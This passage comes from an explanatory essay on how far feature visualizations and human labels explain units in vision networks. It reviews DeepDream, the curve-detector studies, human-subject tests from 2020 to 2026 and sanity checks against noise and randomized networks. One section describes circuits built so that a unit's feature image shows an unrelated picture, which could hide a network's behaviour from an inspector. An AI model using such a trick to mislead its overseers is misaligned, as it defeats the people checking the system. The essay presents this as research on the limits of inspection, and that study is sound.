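| Learned prior | Searches only among pictures that a second network can draw | They resemble the second network's training images |

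A common frequency penalty is total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with brightness 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 has a total variation of 40, while 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 has a total variation of 10. The penalty suppresses static, but it also tends to suppress fur, grass and thin stripes. If a unit responds to thin stripes, a heavy penalty may leave only a blurry band, and a labeler couldn't tell from the picture that the unit responds to stripes.

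Random transformations are a milder intervention. For the 2017 pictures, at each of 2,560 steps, the computer shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern that excites the unit only when every pixel is in the right place rarely survives these changes. The method also assumes that moving an object slightly doesn't change what it is, which is easy to defend.

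Learned priors add the most to the picture. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, from 2016, used a generator network trained to turn a short code *h* into a picture *G*(*h*) resembling the photographs in ImageNet. The computer then searched for the code that maximizes *a*(*G*(*h*)) − *R*(*h*), and the resulting images "look almost real". But the generator has learned what usually appears together in photographs, so it may add a leash to a dog even if the leash does not increase the unit's activation. Nguyen and colleagues also report that these pictures closely resembled the nine real images that most excited the same unit. If so, the synthetic picture is hardly independent confirmation of a label based on those real images.

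Researchers also adjusted the regularizers until they liked the results. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several new ones because earlier versions of the method produced less recognizable images. The Explainable Intelligent Systems essay compares this to exploratory analysis in psychology, where a researcher tries many analyses and keeps the most interesting. Such work can suggest hypotheses, but the essay argues that it can't test whether a network's units are intelligible, because researchers kept the methods that made them look intelligible. This seems right about intelligibility in general, but the problem is smaller when comparing units. If the same settings produce balls for one unit and fur for another, the difference must come from the network or the random start.

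### DeepDream and the published labels

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog, introducing the technique that became known as DeepDream. They first described making an image of a banana from noise, which worked well only if they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images. They then started from photographs and raised the activations of a whole layer instead of one unit.

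DeepDream usually adjusts an image to increase the sum of the squared activations. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so units that are already active get the biggest push. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the first step makes the cloud more birdlike, which activates those units more strongly. After many rounds, a detailed bird appears in the sky. Mordvintsev and colleagues compared this to children finding shapes in clouds, and wrote that even a fairly simple network could "over-interpret an image". Their network produced mostly animals because its training images were mostly of animals, so the bird is evidence about the network and its training, but not about the cloud.

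The post also included pictures that the team had made to activate a network's output for "dumbbell". They showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Anyone who had assumed from the output's name that it responded only to dumbbells would have missed the arms. The team suggested that the network might never have received a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it, but this was a guess. The pictures show that arms raise the output, but not whether arms are necessary for a high output, which would have to be tested with photographs of dumbbells alone.

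Google released the code, and according to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, DeepDream grew into a small art movement. DeepDream's creators meanwhile returned to individual units, and in 2017 they published pictures of every channel in GoogLeNet. Some of the labels in the accompanying article look convincing. Several different pictures generated for unit 9 in layer mixed5a showed several types of ball. They concluded that the unit responds to balls, but the pictures alone don't show whether it would also respond to an orange.

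### The case for a natural science of networks

In March 2020 Olah and colleagues began a series of articles called the Circuits thread. They proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable "circuits", and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called these claims speculative, but reported that after studying neurons for thousands of hours, they believed that neurons, or sometimes other directions, were typically understandable.

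Researchers' case for reading feature images begins with causation, since the optimizer adds something to a synthetic image only if doing so raises the unit's activation. This is not quite true when regularizers are used, because they produce some of the smoothness and color. Still, if the optimizer produces curves every time from different random starts, that is evidence that curves excite the unit.

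The team also found some unexpected units in GoogLeNet's early layers that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurry areas on the other. These "high-low frequency detectors" confused the researchers at first, but they later concluded that the units help find the edges of objects in front of an out-of-focus background. People who only read their own expectations into pictures would be unlikely to come up with such a label. The team also found curve detectors in four networks, but described its evidence for universal features as anecdotal.

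Researchers also disagreed about what should count as good evidence. Some wanted to judge interpretability methods with benchmarks, and others with user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested making factual claims about small parts of a network and trying to falsify them, as a biologist would with an organism. They answered the complaint that such research was too qualitative by saying that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. Robert Hooke's drawings of what he saw through a microscope changed biology.

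The comparison supports looking at pictures before anyone knows what to measure, but it doesn't show how far to trust a label based only on pictures. The Circuits team had a more detailed example for that question.

### The curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in layer mixed3b of GoogLeNet. They chose curves partly because curves are easy to draw, and because skeptics already accepted that networks detect edges, which are only slightly simpler. They divided the label "curve detector" into four claims: that curves themselves cause the units to fire, that the units respond to many kinds of curve, that they have no other function, and that together they cover every orientation.

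When the team rewarded the optimizer for making synthetic images that differed from one another, the images still showed curves, which counts against unit 379 having a second, equally important function. Among photographs, many of the unit's strongest activations came from clocks, so the label "clock detector" would also have fitted those results. The team ruled this out by tracing which units in the previous layer had contributed to the activation. Drawings without clocks also activated the unit, some as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for the dataset.

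The drawings also revealed weaknesses in the curve detectors. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or shape could change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The units also responded to some straight edges and sharp angles, though more strongly as the team rounded the angles into curves. They left gaps in the range of orientations, and units that respond to curves in two directions partly filled these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used a sparse autoencoder to find directions in activation space that respond to curves in the gaps. The 2020 labels were therefore reasonable, but the list of single neurons had left out some of the network's curve features.

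*Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the team's hand-set curve detectors with the originals across many sizes and orientations of curve. The two sets are similar, which is probably the hardest result to explain away, because someone who had only imagined the curves in the pictures could not have built a working copy from that idea.

The tests are less independent than a reader might assume from their number. For instance, the researchers interpreted the weights leading into a curve detector using labels for units in earlier layers, and they had also based those labels partly on feature images. The test with drawn curves is more independent because the researchers knew each curve's angle and radius without consulting the network.

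### How one researcher labeled 800 images

Top-activating examples cannot show what happens when a unit fires weakly. To find out, Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one had activated unit 379. The team had divided the range of activations into bands and drawn the same number of images from each, so the set included images with strong, weak and negative activations.

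| Group | Definition |
|---|---|
| Curve | A curve across most of the image, oriented like the one in the unit's feature visualization |
| Imperfect curve | A similar curve with a clear defect, such as being too flat |
| Unrelated | No curve |
| Opposing curve | A curve more than 45 degrees away from the one in the feature visualization |

The groups matched the activations well. The strongest activations came mostly from curves, weaker ones from imperfect curves, and the most negative ones from opposing curves. Cammarata couldn't see the activations, so he couldn't have adjusted his answers to fit them.

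The labeler didn't see the activations, but he knew the hypothesis, and the definitions referred to the unit's feature visualization. Someone who had never seen that picture might have sorted the images into clocks, wheels and bowls. Because there was only one labeler, nobody can calculate how well two people would have agreed.

After looking at hundreds of curves, he also began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether some faint curves were really there. Many images activated the unit even though he had not classified them as curves or imperfect curves. The team visualized what had activated the unit in these images, found subtle curves in many of them, and concluded that the unit detected curves better than a human. This may be correct, but the team settled the disagreements in the unit's favor using a method similar to the one that produced the original feature image. It would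 be better to have rested labelers classify the disputed images, mixed with similar images that did not activate the unit.

Base rates complicate the result further. Unit 379 fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Suppose that in 10,000 image patches it fires strongly on ten, all of them curves, and stays silent on 8,900. If a labeler marks just 2% of the silent patches as curves, those 178 patches far outnumber the ten. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the groups by how common each activation level is, they similarly found that most of the images classified as curves had activated the unit weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labeling errors and the rarity of clear curves, so they did not report what share of all curves the unit detects.

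They preferred to measure each group's contribution to the unit's average activation. A unit that fires at strength 1 on 90 images and strength 100 on 10 gets about 92% of its total from those 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% for unit 379. The team considered this consistent with the label and attributed the rest to labeling errors and misfiring. A skeptic could reply that 45% is a lot to attribute to errors when no second person checked the labels.

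### Objections and replies

Critics could fairly ask how typical the curve detectors were. The team expected to understand them in a week but spent months. It also sorted the units in the network's first five layers into families, but spent only a few minutes on many of them. Cammarata and colleagues replied that the basics of a family are usually clear at a glance, as they had been for curves. But the team had chosen curves because curves were easy to study, so their success with curves doesn't show how often a first glance is right. To estimate that, researchers would need to write down labels for a random sample of units before testing them.

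At first glance, unit 406 in layer mixed4a seemed to detect upward curves, with a confusing response at two other angles. Photographs suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans viewed at an angle. In the article, the team calls this a good example of how interpretability can be subjective, because distinguishing abstract shapes from real objects in that layer is a judgment call.

Neurons with several meanings were a more basic difficulty. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections between meanings for a single weight. Olah and colleagues accepted that this seriously limited their program. They hoped to "unfold" such neurons into purer features or train networks that don't form them, but in 2020 they could not yet do either for a whole network.

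Feature visualizations also show only what activates a unit most strongly. The Circuits researchers answered this objection by sampling weak and negative activations, but for most published units, readers had only the synthetic picture and the top-activating examples. Olah and colleagues thought these two together already made quite a strong argument.

In October 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued that researchers were far too willing to stop at intuitions gained from individual examples, which should be the start of an investigation. They said that attractive pictures and hand-picked cases make it easy to skip the rest. They argued that untested intuition had created an illusion of progress in two popular kinds of method: saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision, and the study of single neurons.

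Their concern about single neurons came partly from experiments on class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a neuron responds to one category of image than to others. Selective neurons are the easiest to label, but Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* reports that training networks to be less selective could improve their performance. A neuron with a clear label is therefore not necessarily important to the network, and researchers who look for clear labels may spend their time on the wrong neurons. The labels may still be correct, but this finding is a reason not to treat a collection of well-labeled neurons as an explanation of the network.

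Leavitt and Morcos asked researchers to state specific hypotheses that a test could prove wrong. The Circuits team had also asked for falsifiable claims seven months earlier, so the two sides mainly disagreed about how much evidence a quick look at a picture provides. Neither had measured whether feature images help people predict what a unit will do. Other researchers began to test this that same year.

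Researchers have continued to ask for several kinds of evidence. In 2026, *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* classified a unit as selective for a color only if it passed tests using artificial stimuli, natural images and removal of the unit. Five units in three networks passed all the tests.

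## Controlled tests of what people learn from feature images, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, researchers in Tübingen began testing whether people who study a unit's feature images can predict what will activate it. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images did, but neither helped much when the questions were harder. In 2026, another team found that people could answer some of the questions without understanding the unit, so earlier comparisons between networks were unreliable.

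### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a design that later studies adapted. On one side of a screen, a participant sees reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other, reference images that activate it least. Between them are two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range of activations. The participant picks the one they expect to activate the unit strongly and rates their confidence. This is a forced choice, meaning the participant can't decline to answer, so someone who guesses will be right half the time.

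The team used channels from many layers of GoogLeNet. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%. With photographs, they were also more confident than with synthetic images, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner.

Synthetic images therefore do contain useful information about a unit. Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this design by saying that researchers mainly want to know how units respond to natural images. This is reasonable, but it means the experiment didn't test whether synthetic images are better at showing what causes an activation.

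A high score on this task is also weak evidence that a person would give the unit the right label. Suppose a trial for unit 143, which responds to fur, shows photographs of a dog and a truck. A participant who thinks the unit responds to dogs' heads will choose the dog, and so will one who thinks it responds to fur. A participant could also choose the dog because it generally resembles the reference images, without having any label in mind.

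The second experiment had 23 participants, some of whom had experience with feature visualization or at least with this kind of network. The experts did not do significantly better than lay people, which the team had not expected. With so few participants, the team could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it would probably have seen a large advantage for experts. In the first experiment, participants did not do significantly better on units that researchers had hand-picked for interpretability than on random ones. This is mildly reassuring about published pictures, at least in a test this easy.

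The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, participants scored 73% if it was a photograph and about 65% if it was synthetic. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and couldn't tell how.

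### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could work out which part of an image mattered to a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

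This task can distinguish between labels that the earlier one could not. If one square covers a dog's head and the other covers its back, "dog's head" and "fur" may lead to different choices. But the squares were all 90 by 90 pixels, so one could easily cover both the eyes and the fur around them.

The team tested five groups of 50 online participants. People who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time, because they could guess that the more prominent part of the photograph mattered. Those who saw nine synthetic images scored 67%, and those who saw photographs or a mixture did about as well. Two simple rules that ignore the reference images scored 63%. One was to choose the copy in which the main object was less hidden, and the other the copy whose square covered a more uniform area, such as sky. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points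 higher than the online participants.

Participants also disagreed in their choices. The average kappa between pairs was at most 0.40, and people who had seen synthetic images were relatively inconsistent. If they had each worked out the same cause from the same pictures, they should have agreed more.

The test may have been too hard to reveal a real advantage for any type of picture. One group saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. Even these participants did no better than the others who saw reference images. Scores did tend to rise when the two squares had very different effects on the unit. Still, if synthetic images made causes as clear as their supporters hoped, they should have raised scores by more than seven percentage points.

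### More networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) again used the choice between two photographs, this time with nine networks. The study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed all the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million adjustable parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

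Larger networks and larger datasets did not make units easier to understand. With photographs as reference images, participants scored around 80% for every network, and slightly lower for the newest networks than for GoogLeNet. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every network the team tested them on. They helped more for a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images than for the ordinary version of the same network, which fits the idea that static-like patterns are part of the problem.

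The team then made the task harder for units from two of the networks. The two photographs in the middle of the screen had previously come from the very ends of the unit's range. Now the strongly activating one came from the 99th percentile of activations. In a collection of 50,000 images, that would be roughly the 500th strongest, so the unit still responds to it more than to almost any other image. Scores fell sharply, to nearly 50% with synthetic images. They fell further with photographs from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

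The harder photographs may activate a unit for a different reason than the reference images do, in which case nobody could fairly expect people to choose correctly. The team checked whether the units' activations formed separate clusters, which would suggest that strong and moderate activations had different causes, and found a single smooth distribution. This makes a difference in causes less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two causes can produce overlapping activations. Either way, a label based on the top nine images may describe those images well but be a poor guide to the next 500.

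The units that people understood best in the easy task were not necessarily the ones they understood best in the harder one, so a researcher can't use an easy test to select units whose labels will hold up more generally. The team estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) tried to establish the most that people could learn from synthetic images. Participants had to match five sets of example photographs to the synthetic images, much as clinicians once matched Rorschach protocols to case histories. Vague impressions are less useful in a matching task, but if each set has exactly one partner, a participant who recognizes four sets can get the fifth by elimination, so a correct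 answer doesn't always mean that the person understood the unit. The researchers concluded that the synthetic images did not explain the units well enough.

### A circuit that fakes a feature visualization

Feature images can also be misleading in themselves. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2024) built networks in which a unit's feature visualization had nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

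In one example, they wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut. They started with GoogLeNet's existing units for feathers (*F*) and donuts (*D*). They then added a small classifier, *E*, that gives 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, since a feature visualization starts as random noise and never looks like a photograph. The new unit's activation, *A*, works out as

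*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)),

where *k* is a very large number. For a photograph, *E* is 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a synthetic image, *E* is 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. Suppose *k* is 1,000. A photograph of a feather with *F* = 30 and *D* = 2 gives *A* = 0 + 30. When a computer tries to raise *A* by adjusting a synthetic image, only *D* has any effect, so the result is a donut.

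The team repeated this for every unit in the last layer and could make their feature images show any picture it chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The team also developed a method that needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually produce much larger activations than photographs do, so the team added units that stay inactive for natural inputs but dominate when activations become unusually large. In another network, this made the feature images of all 512 units in a layer look almost the same without changing the network's accuracy.

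Geirhos and colleagues describe a company that might use such a trick to hide something from a regulator, but they consider such scenarios rarely plausible and present the circuits mainly as a proof of concept. An inspector who also looked at photographs would see feathers where the synthetic image shows a donut. But other researchers have found ways to manipulate top-activating examples too, so an inspector who doesn't trust a network's developer needs to test the unit on new images.

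### Different paths in an ordinary network

The fake circuit works because photographs and synthetic images take different paths through it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked whether the same thing happens in an unmodified GoogLeNet. They used its final-layer units because their correct labels are known. For example, one unit represents the network's answer "cat".

For each earlier layer, they measured how similarly two images activated its units. They compared photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and synthetic images with photographs of the class they were supposed to represent. They then put the results on a scale:

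(synthetic similarity − different-class similarity) / (same-class similarity − different-class similarity).

A score of 1 means that the synthetic image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of airplanes do. For example, if the similarity to cat photographs were 0.32 for the synthetic image, 0.30 for airplane photographs and 0.50 for other cat photographs, the score would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

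The scores were close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference is unsurprising, because a synthetic image may lack the grass, sky or furniture found in photographs of the same thing. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features such as edges and colors may differ. But researchers had described some of the middle layers as responding to parts of objects, and a good synthetic image of a cat should activate the same part detectors as a photograph of one.

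The result is strong evidence against using these synthetic images to explain how the network recognizes a photograph, but weaker evidence against using them to label units. "Cat" is the correct label for the cat unit even if the synthetic image activates it by an unusual path. The check also covered only the final layer's units, so it doesn't show how well synthetic images represent units in the middle of the network, which are the ones researchers most often need to label.

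### What the impossibility proof assumes

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a feature visualization cannot guarantee correct predictions about a unit. In their proof, a person receives the images that activate the unit most and least, along with both activation values, and must predict the unit's activation for any other image.

If activations range from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.5 for every image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. The proof shows that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting from the two extreme images and their activations can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any unit, there could be another with the same two extreme images and activations but very different behavior in between, so any prediction will be badly wrong for one of them.

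The proof covers even very simple units, as long as they receive more than one number. Suppose a unit receives two pixels, *p* and *q*, each between 0 and 1, and its activation is *wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*, with *w* between 0 and 1. Whatever the value of *w*, the strongest image has both pixels fully bright and the weakest has both dark. But when only *p* is bright, the activation is *w*, which could be 0.1 or 0.9, so we can't tell from these images which pixel matters more. If the unit received only one pixel and its activation rose in a straight line, the two extremes would be enough to predict the activations in between.

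The proof shows that predictions can't be guaranteed to succeed, but it doesn't show that they will usually fail. Borowski's participants did much better than chance with synthetic images, perhaps because real units behave more regularly than the mathematical worst case. The proof also assumes that the person has no other evidence, so it does not apply to researchers like the Circuits team, who also tested their units on many other images. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

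### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues pointed out that participants choosing between two photographs can get the right answer without knowing what a unit responds to. In their example, the images that activate a unit least make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common. A participant can still answer correctly by matching one of the two photographs to the weakly activating images and choosing the other.

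To find out how often this happens, the team repeated the 2023 test for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 but replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. Such images contain hardly any information about what excites the unit, so people who relied on them should have been right about half the time. Instead, participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above 50%.

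A simple model shows what these figures might mean. If people can eliminate the wrong photograph in a share *e* of trials and guess in the rest, their accuracy will be

*e* + (1 − *e*) / 2.

An accuracy of 60.0% then corresponds to elimination in 20% of trials, and 53.6% corresponds to about 7%. The weak images for ResNet-50's units may have had more obvious themes.

The difference matters because researchers had used this test to compare networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, which suggested that ResNet-50 was slightly easier to understand. Subtracting each network's new baseline reversed the ranking. Colin and colleagues found that people scored 23 percentage points above the baseline for ResNet-50 and 27 points above it for ViT-B/32 (26.4 without rounding).

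The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. ResNet-50 started from a higher baseline, so it had less room to improve. One can allow for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, as kappa does with agreement:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This gives about 0.57 for both networks (0.23 / 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.264 / 0.464 for ViT-B/32). Neither correction is exact, because people who had useful reference images may have relied less on elimination than people who didn't, but ResNet-50's apparent lead disappears under both.

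Borowski's team had included trials without reference images, in which people scored close to 50%. These trials could not reveal the problem, because they removed the weak images along with the strong ones. Elimination may also explain some of the advantage of photographs in that study, since a weak photograph in the middle of the screen is easier to match to other weak photographs than to synthetic images. It can't explain all of the advantage, because photographs still did better when participants saw only one strongly activating image and no weak ones. The test with covered squares had no weak reference images either, so this form of elimination can't have affected its results.

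### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. In both, participants study a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs, and nine heatmaps showing which parts of those photographs activate the unit. They then either click where they expect to find the feature in a new photograph, or describe the feature in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

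The team used directions from sparse autoencoders to avoid the problem of polysemantic neurons, which some of the same researchers discuss in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2026). They selected directions that mattered to each network's classification of the same 559 photographs, which gave about 500 to 1,300 directions per network.

For the clicking task, the team made a heatmap of the new photograph and gave each click a "localizability" score. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the pixel the person clicked, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

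0.5 × *p* / *m* if *p* is below *m*, and
0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise.

Suppose the average activation falls at the 70th percentile, so *m* is 0.7. A click on a pixel at the 85th percentile scores 0.75, and a click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call the score "chance-anchored" because 0.5 always corresponds to a pixel with average activation, however much of the photograph the feature occupies.

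However, a person who clicks at random would average 0.75 − *m* / 2, which usually isn't 0.5. That average is 0.40 in this example and 0.30 if *m* is 0.9. Besides, people who haven't understood a feature don't click at random. They may click on the main object, which worked fairly well in the test with covered squares. To measure the effect of this habit, researchers would need to have people click without any explanation of the feature.

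A high score on the clicking task shows that people can find the feature in a photograph they haven't seen before. It doesn't show that they would name the feature correctly, because someone who thinks a unit responds to eyes and someone who thinks it responds to dogs' faces will click in nearly the same place.

The team scored the written descriptions in two ways. For "plausibility", they used CLIP, a model that compares text with images, to measure how well a description matched the most strongly activating parts of the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with images of other features averaged 0.19, and actual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. For "agreement", they used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

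A high agreement score is evidence only of reliability. Plausibility is closer to validity, but CLIP compares each description with the same photographs the person studied. A high plausibility score shows that the description fits those photographs, not that it names what activates the unit. For example, "dog" will score well if the unit responds to fur and all nine photographs show dogs.

### Results for six networks

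The analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from photographs with category labels. The other four networks are foundation models, trained on large collections of images for many different uses. The table shows each network's median scores on the two tasks (localizability is out of 100) and its average confidence rating.

| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
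|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, which is about the same size, on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The size of the gap depends on the scoring method. When the team rescored the same clicks using heatmaps made with a different technique, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from more than six points to 1.4 (73.8 versus 72.4).

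Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and how well a network classified or segmented images. But they tested only six networks, and one of the correlations was as strong as −0.77, so this is weak evidence that there is no relationship. It is safer to conclude that a more capable network isn't automatically easier to understand, which agrees with the 2023 results.

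Networks whose features occupied small, well-defined areas scored much better, with a correlation of 0.91 between this property and localizability. The 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units. Both results can be right, because one compares networks, the other compares units, and the tasks were different. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, between the ordinary version of DINOv2 and one adjusted to match people's judgments of similarity. The adjusted version was significantly easier to interpret. Its features also tended to be more localized, though the adjustment may have changed other things that helped people too.

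Testing people is expensive, so researchers often judge sparse autoencoders by automatic measures, such as how few directions are active at once. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports that the established measures of this kind did not correlate with one another for image networks. They also did not correlate with a score that the team had checked in a study with people, which measures how well a language model can predict a direction's activations from a written explanation. Researchers therefore can't assume that people will find an autoencoder's directions easier to label if it does well on one automatic measure.

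### Confident descriptions of unclear features

People were most confident when they described DINOv2's features, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5. But they agreed with each other least about those features, and DINOv2 also came last for localizability and second to last for plausibility.

The differences in confidence were small, since the lowest average was 3.38. DINOv2's exact rank depends on the scoring, and with one alternative to CLIP, DINOv2's descriptions were the most plausible of the four foundation models. Higher confidence sometimes accompanied better results. ViT-B had the second-highest confidence and the best localizability and agreement, and Borowski's participants had been more confident with photographs, which did help them more. Across the six networks, confidence had a correlation of 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

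These are averages for whole networks, but Colin and colleagues also show individual features that people named confidently but inaccurately, and others that they named well despite having little confidence. A team that publishes only the labels it feels sure about will therefore keep some wrong labels and discard some right ones. People's confidence in describing DINOv2's features may help explain why other researchers had treated it as a reference for interpretable features.

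## Comparisons with noise, random directions and untrained networks, 2003 to 2026

Researchers can test how reliable confident labels are by checking how often people give them when there is nothing to find. They can test automatic methods similarly by running them on an untrained network. Several popular methods have done badly in such comparisons, but the results depend on which baseline researchers choose.

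### A letter in noise and a dead salmon

In 2003 the psychologists Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed people thousands of images of random noise and told them that half contained a faint letter S. None of the images did, but the participants often reported seeing one. When Gosselin and Schyns averaged the images that had prompted a "yes" and subtracted the average of the others, the result looked like an S.

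The noise contained no letter, so the S came from the participants. They said "yes" slightly more often when a few dark pixels happened to fall where they expected the letter's strokes. This effect is tiny for any one pixel, so the method needs many trials. Suppose every pixel is black or white at random, and someone says "yes" to 5,000 images and "no" to 15,000. If a pixel has no influence on the answers, the share of images in which it is black will usually differ between the two groups by about one percentage point or less. A pixel that is black in 53% of the "yes" images and 50% of the others would stand out.

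The participants expected a letter because the researchers had promised one. People who label units are in a similar position, since the question "What does this unit respond to?" implies there is an answer.

Statistical methods can also show patterns that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain where the signal appeared related to the emotions in the photographs.

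The mistake was failing to correct for multiple comparisons. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the analysis tests each one separately. With 10,000 cubes and a threshold that chance alone passes one time in 1,000, about ten cubes will pass even in a dead brain. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, each cube would have to pass a threshold of 0.05 / 10,000, or 0.000005. A researcher who searches 10,000 units for one that responds to faces needs a similar correction.

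*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from 2018. The team randomized all of its weights, then found patterns of activation that seemed related to whether a film review was positive. They expected a correction for multiple comparisons to remove these results. They were more worried about results that are far better than guessing but no better than a random network's, because the correction doesn't remove those.

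### Saliency maps of randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this kind of test to saliency maps, which supposedly highlight what influenced a network's decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map shows what the network has learned, it should change a great deal when the learned weights are replaced.

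The Gradient and GradCAM methods passed this test. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed no matter how much of the network the team randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a network.

Other methods were harder to judge by eye. One of them multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel. Suppose four pixels have values 0, 0, 5 and 5. If their gradients in the trained network are 2, −1, 3 and −2, the map is 0, 0, 15 and −10. If a randomized network has gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 3, the map is 0, 0, −10 and 15. The signs have flipped, so the maps differ on which pixels favor the decision, but both are blank where the image is dark and strong where it is bright. In the experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after the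 team had randomized several parts of the network.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the category labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled a 7. Networks trained on these labels memorized them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst who judged by eye could mistake maps from these networks for legitimate explanations.

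A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results of the weight-randomizing test depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, even a good map has little else to highlight. The reply used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. On these pictures, both the plain gradient method and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The 2018 failure was therefore partly due to the test images. Still, nobody could have told from the original maps alone whether the network had been trained.

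### Ten sentences at a time

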